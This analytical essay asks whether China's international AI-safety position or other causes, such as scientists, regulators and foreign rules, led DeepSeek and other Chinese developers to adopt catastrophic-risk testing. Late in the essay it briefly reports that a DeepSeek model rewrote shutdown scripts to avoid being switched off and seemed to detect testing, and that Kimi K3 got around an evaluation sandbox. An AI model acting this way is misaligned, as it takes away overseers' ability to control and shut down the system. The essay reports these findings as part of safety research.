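The first version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework defines red lines as limits that a model must never cross and yellow lines as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and needs only routine release and monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should stop developing or deploying it. These zones depend on what the model can do, so they do not change when a competitor releases a model.

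DeepSeek combined this idea with its comparative tiers, and the two methods can give different results. A model might be in L1 because better open models exist but still cross a yellow line. The framework would then call for more caution than DeepSeek's tier does.

The reference shows that DeepSeek's drafters knew the framework, but not how much of it they adopted. If they adopted its categories, evaluators would know which disasters to consider. Evaluators would also know when to stop if the policy included the framework's limits, but those would be hard to reconcile with its reliance on judgement instead of fixed numbers.

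### The committee fits China's ethics rules

DeepSeek probably based its committee on China's trial rules for ethics review in science and technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued them in September 2023, and they took effect that December. Under these rules, an organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas should set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members, one chair and some vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size, a similar leadership structure and nearly the same name.

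Press accounts do not report that DeepSeek cites the rules, so the connection is inferred from the resemblance. But the number seven seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and a Chinese developer that has to set up such a committee anyway could easily give it the job of approving releases.

The committee seems to fall short of the rules on outside membership. The trial measures call for members from outside the organisation, while DeepSeek reportedly invites outside experts only when necessary. The company may have appointed outside members without announcing it.

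The rules also give no reason for the committee to consider cyberattacks or self-replication. Their list of AI work that needs a second review by outside experts includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks, but does not mention models that could help someone make a weapon. DeepSeek apparently took a type of committee that Chinese law already provided for and gave it a task from the international discussion of frontier AI.

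The ministries issued these rules shortly before Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, so the Initiative can't have been the reason for them. Officials may have been drafting both at the same time, however.

### Older models for the release conditions

The policy is a frontier safety framework, a type of document that developers outside China had been publishing for three years. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first in late 2023, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. DeepSeek therefore had many examples to study, but the list does not show which ones it read.

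The comparison with other models also has a precedent in the EU Code. The Code lets a developer do less work on a new model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", but the developer must have good grounds to think the reference model's risks are acceptable. As reported, DeepSeek does not require such grounds for the open models it uses for comparison. The resemblance is loose, and DeepSeek could easily have thought of the tiers itself, since a company that publishes weights will naturally ask what people can already download.

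The tests without server filters need not have come from a foreign source either. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's server filters, and Chinese regulators had already acknowledged that users can remove an open model's safeguards.

### No reported reference to the three international documents

No press account of the policy mentions a reference to the 2023 Initiative, the 2024 Declaration or the 2025 Action Plan. The 12-page policy may still cite one of them, because a reporter might consider a mention of Xi's Initiative too routine to report. But ChinaTechNews did report the policy's reference to the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which fewer of its readers would have recognised.

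The Initiative could still have influenced the policy indirectly, through TC260's safety framework. Lin (2025) wrote in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the framework's first version was closely tied to the Initiative. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework's core aim had grown in version 2.0 from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. A company that wanted to show regulators it shared this aim would have good reason to include loss of control in its policy.

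This might explain why DeepSeek chose the subject, but not how DeepSeek defined it, since the Initiative does not define "human control". DeepSeek's definition, which runs from self-replication to power-seeking, uses the wording of the EU Code.

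## Did the state's international position cause the change? Weighing the explanations

DeepSeek's definition of loss of control uses European wording, but a company trying to satisfy the Chinese government could still borrow a good definition from abroad. Explaining why Chinese developers began testing for catastrophic risks also requires looking at when they acted, who acted before them, and what else could have motivated them.

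The change to be explained is fairly small, consisting mainly of DeepSeek's reported but unpublished evaluation of 2025, Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights, and DeepSeek's outside evaluation and risk policy of late 2026. A good explanation also has to account for why most Chinese releases still came without published safety results.

### What would have happened without the documents

The counterfactual effect of China's three international documents is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without them. The documents could have affected whether developers tested for catastrophic risks and disclosed the results at all. They could also have affected timing, for example by bringing forward to 2025 a test that would otherwise have happened in 2027. Finally, they could have affected the form of testing and disclosure. Without the documents, DeepSeek might have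 run the same tests in the same month but reported them only to a regulator, or it might have tested for cyberattacks and ignored loss of control.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as the state's international position. Here, it means the three documents and the speeches in which Chinese leaders repeat them to foreign audiences. If China had issued no documents but had still gone to the Bletchley Park summit, its scientists would still have met the founders of the British and American safety institutes. A wider definition would include China's participation in international safety talks, without which CnAISDA would probably not exist. But CnAISDA had little visible effect on developers, so the wider definition may not change the answer much.

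### How process tracing works

Statistics can't measure this effect because China issued the documents once, to everyone, so there is no comparison group of similar Chinese developers that the documents didn't reach. Political scientists often handle such cases with process tracing, in which they study one sequence of events closely and look for the traces that each possible cause would have left.

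A finding supports an explanation only if it would be less likely under the rival explanations. For example, DeepSeek published its policy 16 months after the Action Plan, but it could have done so for any of several reasons, so the timing is almost no evidence that the plan was the cause. A dated letter in which the CAC asked DeepSeek for biological-risk results "to implement the Initiative" would be much stronger evidence, because it would be very unlikely to exist unless the state's position had mattered.

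Finding no sign of influence is evidence against it only if such a sign would probably have been seen. Chinese regulators rarely publish their letters to companies, so the lack of a known letter is weak evidence. The lack of a citation in a public document is somewhat stronger evidence.

### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
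| The state's international position | Testing grows after the documents | Companies cite the documents or use their terms | Leaders and diplomats, then ministries, then companies |
| Domestic regulators with their own reasons | Testing follows new rules, standards or inspections | Terms from the CAC, TC260 or Chinese ethics rules | Regulators |
| Foreign examples and markets | Testing follows foreign pledges and laws, or threats to sales abroad | Terms from the Seoul commitments or EU law | Foreign companies and lawmakers |
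| Chinese scientists and safety organisations | Testing follows scientists' warnings and findings | Terms from Chinese technical frameworks | Scientists, who then advise or work for companies |
| Rising capabilities and incidents | Testing follows a jump in capability or a frightening event | Reasons based on what models can do | Developers with the strongest models |

These explanations are hard to tell apart by timing because several possible causes date from the same month. In July 2025, China released the Action Plan, CAICT and other institutions expanded the industry pledge, the EU published its Code of Practice, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its tests for catastrophic risks. News of DeepSeek's own evaluation came two months later, and that evaluation could be a response to any of these events.

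The next table compares the explanations with the main findings. A plus means the finding is more likely if the explanation is right than if it is wrong, a minus means the finding is less likely, and a zero means it is about equally likely either way. The signs are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with a few of them.

| Finding | State's position | Regulators | Foreign examples | Scientists | Capabilities |
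|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's first framework names the Initiative and copies its testing clause | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TC260 wrote more about catastrophic risk while China's international documents had less on it | − | + | 0 | + | + |
| The 2024 industry pledge shares wording with the Seoul commitments and cites no Chinese document | − | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek reportedly tested for frontier risks by September 2025 and published nothing | 0 | + | − | 0 | − |
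| Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights after the model's cyber skills improved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| DeepSeek's definition of loss of control matches the EU Code | − | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's red lines refer to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | − | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| DeepSeek's committee resembles the one in China's ethics rules | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most releases have no published safety results | − | + | − | 0 | 0 |

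Some findings are much stronger than others, so adding up the signs would be a mistake, but the pattern in the first column is still informative. Its only plus comes from a text that a state committee wrote, and every finding about a company's own conduct is neutral or unfavourable. The Initiative clearly influenced the regulators' wording, but little of that influence appears in what developers later wrote.

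The table can't show private pressure. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Premier Li Qiang invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report, as Singer noted. Liang soon met Xi as well. Six months later Li announced the Action Plan. So the people behind China's international position could easily have told DeepSeek in person to take safety seriously. No public account of these meetings mentions safety testing, but public accounts probably wouldn't mention it even if it had come up. This possibility is a good reason not to put the chance of a direct effect near zero.

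### Scientists who spoke before the state did

Chinese experts were warning about catastrophic risk before China had an international position on it. In May 2023, five months before Xi announced the Initiative, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese scientists built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The Initiative doesn't mention most of these subjects, so it can't have been the source of the benchmark's list.

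The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known channel between these scientists and their foreign colleagues. Chinese and Western experts use them to write joint statements about existential risks from rogue AI or malicious use. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is a main convener, and Xue Lan had signed two of the three statements by mid-2025. The statements do not bind companies, and no developer is known to have run a test because of one. But Yao and Xue are also respected in China, so a warning they agree on with foreign scientists could reach Chinese officials and laboratories without going through diplomats.

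DeepSeek's outside evaluation is the clearest case of scientists influencing a developer. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro 0813 model for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the four areas of DeepSeek's policy if biological and chemical risks are counted as one. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. A company that only wanted a certificate for its regulator could have chosen a tester that usually leaves names out of its results, such as CAICT.

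Still, DeepSeek may already have decided, for commercial or political reasons, that it needed an evaluation before it looked for a competent safety organisation, so the hiring doesn't show that the organisation persuaded it to be tested. The five areas are also very close to those in the EU Code, which Concordia AI knows well. It is therefore much easier to show that the scientists influenced the form of DeepSeek's testing than that they influenced the decision to test.

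### Foreign rules and foreign customers

The wording of both the industry pledge and DeepSeek's policy supports foreign examples more than the other explanations. Chinese developers also have a motive to follow those examples, because they have a lot to lose abroad. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of the platform's downloads, more than American models. The article also mentions reports of possible American restrictions on Chinese models, which nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed.

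Worries about these models were growing when DeepSeek published its policy. That October, Hodge (2026) reported in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators and national authorities feared companies were taking on serious risks by adopting cheap Chinese AI, sometimes without knowing it. A model card with safety results would give a nervous customer something to show its compliance department.

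But DeepSeek left out the measurable thresholds that European regulators ask for, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to satisfy them. Its internal organisation also matches the Code only loosely. The Code requires a developer to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. DeepSeek's committee handles oversight, and the separation between its evaluators and its release managers partly serves as assurance. Press accounts mention no counterpart to risk ownership or to support and monitoring.

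Chinese reporters also saw the policy as part of an international trend among companies. Liu Xiaojie grouped it with OpenAI's 18 November 2026 account of its risk management and a 30 November proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Both were probably too recent to have caused the policy, since a company is unlikely to design three risk tiers, set up a committee and write 12 pages in two weeks, let alone three days. If DeepSeek was imitating foreign companies, it was more likely following the safety frameworks they had published since 2023. The November announcements could at most have affected when DeepSeek published the policy.

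### Regulators who prefer private reports

Pressure from domestic regulators also explains why developers say little about their testing. A developer that tests because a regulator might ask has no need to tell anyone else. Chang and Hsiao linked the secrecy around DeepSeek's 2025 evaluation to Beijing's cautious approach, which they said drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If they are right, the state may have both encouraged testing and discouraged disclosure.

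Domestic policy could explain the change without diplomacy. A tightening of control after DeepSeek's success would fit the domestic cycle described in Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). The sequence of events in late 2026 also hints at a domestic cause. In September, a contributor to TC260's new framework described third-party checks on companies' self-assessments, and by November DeepSeek had an outside evaluation. The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards already allowed developers to commission third-party safety assessments.

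The weakness of the regulatory explanation is that regulators' binding tests mostly concern content. If DeepSeek had mainly been trying to anticipate the CAC, it could have taken its red lines from TC260's framework, which the CAC oversees. Instead, it referred to the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Regulatory pressure may explain why DeepSeek has a committee and why it kept quiet in 2025, but it doesn't easily explain why the company's policy covers self-replication in European terms.

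### What changed in 2026

DeepSeek said it adopted the policy because models had become much more capable and more and more research suggested that frontier models might already have the potential to cause systemic harm, according to IT Home. Companies usually give reasons that make them look responsible, so this isn't decisive. But DeepSeek could have gained some political credit by citing Xi's Initiative as well, and no press account reports that it mentioned the Initiative.

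Alarming events help to explain why Z.ai delayed releasing its weights and DeepSeek published a policy in the second half of 2026, when China's international position had been in place for almost three years. By then, China's minister of state security had warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos threatened the country's critical infrastructure, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a testing sandbox at the British AI Security Institute.

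The minister's warning wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing of Chinese models, though. He was worried about foreign models that attackers might use against China, and an obvious response is to give Chinese defenders strong models of their own, which would favour faster releases. A finding about a Chinese model, like the one on Kimi K3, gives Chinese developers a more direct reason to test.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. DeepSeek's policy would put a model like that in the lowest tier in every area and require none of the extra checks. So DeepSeek wasn't reacting to an exceptionally dangerous model of its own, and the policy placed little burden on it at first.

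On the other hand, when Concordia AI tested the model without added guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia AI urged caution about these results because the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. But a developer that publishes its weights could hardly ignore such a large gap, and DeepSeek's policy requires tests without server filters for this reason.

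Rising capabilities can't explain everything either. DeepSeek's reported evaluation came months before the alarms of 2026, and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, when Chinese models were far weaker. Rising capabilities probably affected when developers acted publicly more than whether they looked for these dangers at all.

### When the message abroad was hostile to testing

China's international message did not always favour safety testing. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on leading laboratories to slow down, which the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Two days later, The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the state-backed newspaper Global Times had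 called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Global Times followed the editorial on 18 September with a longer article that dealt more directly with testing. In it, Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that stricter safety tests, third-party audits and compliance requirements would raise barriers to entry, since established leaders could pay for them but later entrants would struggle. A Chinese developer who read this might conclude that a demand for more testing was an American trick.

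If developers followed China's international message, such articles should have made them more reluctant to commission audits and publish the results. Yet DeepSeek did both within three months, while part of that message discouraged it. This counts against the state's position being the main cause.

This case is weaker than it looks, however. Global Times is a newspaper, and neither it nor an academic it quotes sets policy. It was criticizing a slowdown led by American companies. Its reporters acknowledged that legitimate safety concerns need global discussion, and its editorial warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Xi and TC260 were still talking about human control that same month.

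DeepSeek's policy also fits the official line fairly well. The company promised to keep publishing weights, argued that openness helps research and the economy, and offered to manage the risks without slowing down. If the state's position influenced the policy, it plausibly did so by encouraging this combination of safety and openness. But the match is weak evidence of influence, because DeepSeek was publishing its weights long before the dispute and had its own commercial reasons to continue.

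### A worked example with illustrative numbers

DeepSeek's policy cites the Chinese scientists' framework, published by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and, as far as press accounts show, no diplomatic text. Suppose someone considers only two explanations for the policy, the state's international position and the influence of Chinese scientists, and thinks them equally likely. How far should this evidence shift that person's belief?

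Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief for someone with limited information. In this approach, one estimates how likely the trace would be under each explanation, then divides one estimate by the other to get the likelihood ratio. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | If the state's position was the main cause | If scientists were the main cause |
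|---|---|---|
| Chance that the policy cites the technical framework | 40% | 75% |
| Chance that such a policy cites no diplomatic text | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of both | 20% | 60% |

The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3 in favour of the scientists. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Even odds become 3 to 1, so the probability that the scientists caused the change rises from 50% to 75%. Someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the state's position would end at 4 to 3, and would still think it the more likely cause.

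The policy might cite the Initiative even though no reporter has mentioned it. Assuming reporters would miss such a citation 40% of the time, the chance of seeing no reported citation rises from 50% to 70% if the state's position caused the change, and from 80% to 88% if the scientists did. The ratio favoring the scientists' explanation falls to about 2.4, and the probability of that explanation ends at about 70%.

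A more important doubt is that Chinese developers may hardly ever cite diplomatic texts in technical policies, whatever prompted those policies. Suppose they would leave such texts out 90% of the time if the state's position caused the change, and 95% of the time if the scientists did. The omission would then be almost no evidence for either explanation, and most of the remaining ratio, about 2, would come from the citation of the framework. The 2024 industry pledge gives this view some support, because it didn't cite the Initiative either, even though bodies under a ministry organised it.

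Fairfield and Charman caution that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. They value the method partly because it shows where people disagree, and here people disagree mostly about what a company influenced by diplomacy would write. Other Chinese developers' policies, once there are some, would help settle that.

It would also be wrong to treat the Concordia AI evaluation as separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Once DeepSeek was working with Concordia AI, a reference to Concordia AI's framework was not very surprising under either explanation. The two pieces of evidence come largely from one relationship, so counting both in full would exaggerate the case for the scientists.

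### Did the state's position give others permission?

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the explanations are compatible. In China, an official or scientist who wants to work on a sensitive subject needs some sign that the leadership approves. The Initiative gave that sign by endorsing human control and risk-based testing in Xi's own name. After that, a TC260 drafter could describe an AI that seizes power without seeming eccentric, and a company could hire safety researchers without seeming to side with foreign critics. On this view, the scientists provided the ideas and Europe provided the wording, but neither would have had much influence without the state's approval.

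This serious objection undermines the worked example. If the state's position worked by giving scientists room to act, one would expect policy to cite scientists. Testing the idea requires restating the explanations so that they exclude each other. Either scientists and regulators would have got about as far without the documents, or the lack of permission would have stopped or delayed them.

Some evidence suggests that the Initiative played an enabling role. TC260 gave the Initiative as the purpose of its first framework, after a CAC official had proposed using the Initiative to guide standards. Singer has noted that China often praises the Bletchley Declaration and regards the Initiative as complementary to it. Having its own text may have made it easier for China to sign a declaration that Britain had organised.

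However, the people concerned already seem to have had a good deal of permission. An advisory body to a Chinese ministry called for human control of AI in 2021, and prominent Chinese academics signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Domestic sources later gave permission too. After the party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily that China should research "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of general-purpose models, according to Singer and colleagues. By 2026 a developer looking for political cover could cite several texts. One was Xi's speech in Shanghai that July, which was part of China's diplomacy, so the state's position abroad may still have contributed.

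The best evidence that the Initiative enabled safety testing would be a project that superiors refused or postponed before October 2023 and approved afterwards, if the people involved recall that the Initiative was the deciding reason. Researchers could look for such cases by interviewing people at TC260, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Researchers could also compare work on risks the Initiative covers with work on risks it omits. The Initiative covers human control and misuse by terrorists but not biology. If it mattered because it gave developers permission to work on the subjects it covers, Chinese work on loss of control should have grown sooner or faster than work on biological risks. There is little sign of that so far. TC260 took up both subjects in its first framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for both in July 2025, and CAICT gave loss of control a fairly low priority.

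A third check comes from the Action Plan, which narrowed the permission by dropping the Initiative's wording on terrorists and loss of control. TC260 wrote more about both soon afterward, so it evidently didn't need the newest international text to mention them. But the Initiative remained official policy, so the permission it gave may still have applied.

Permission probably matters more for disclosure than for testing. A developer can test a model in private without asking anyone, but it takes a political risk when it publishes a bad result. The clearest evidence that the state's international position enabled the change would therefore be a regulator's assurance to a company that a published finding would not count against its model's approval. Nobody has reported such an assurance. DeepSeek still did not disclose the results of the evaluation it finished in 2025, almost two years after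 the Initiative.
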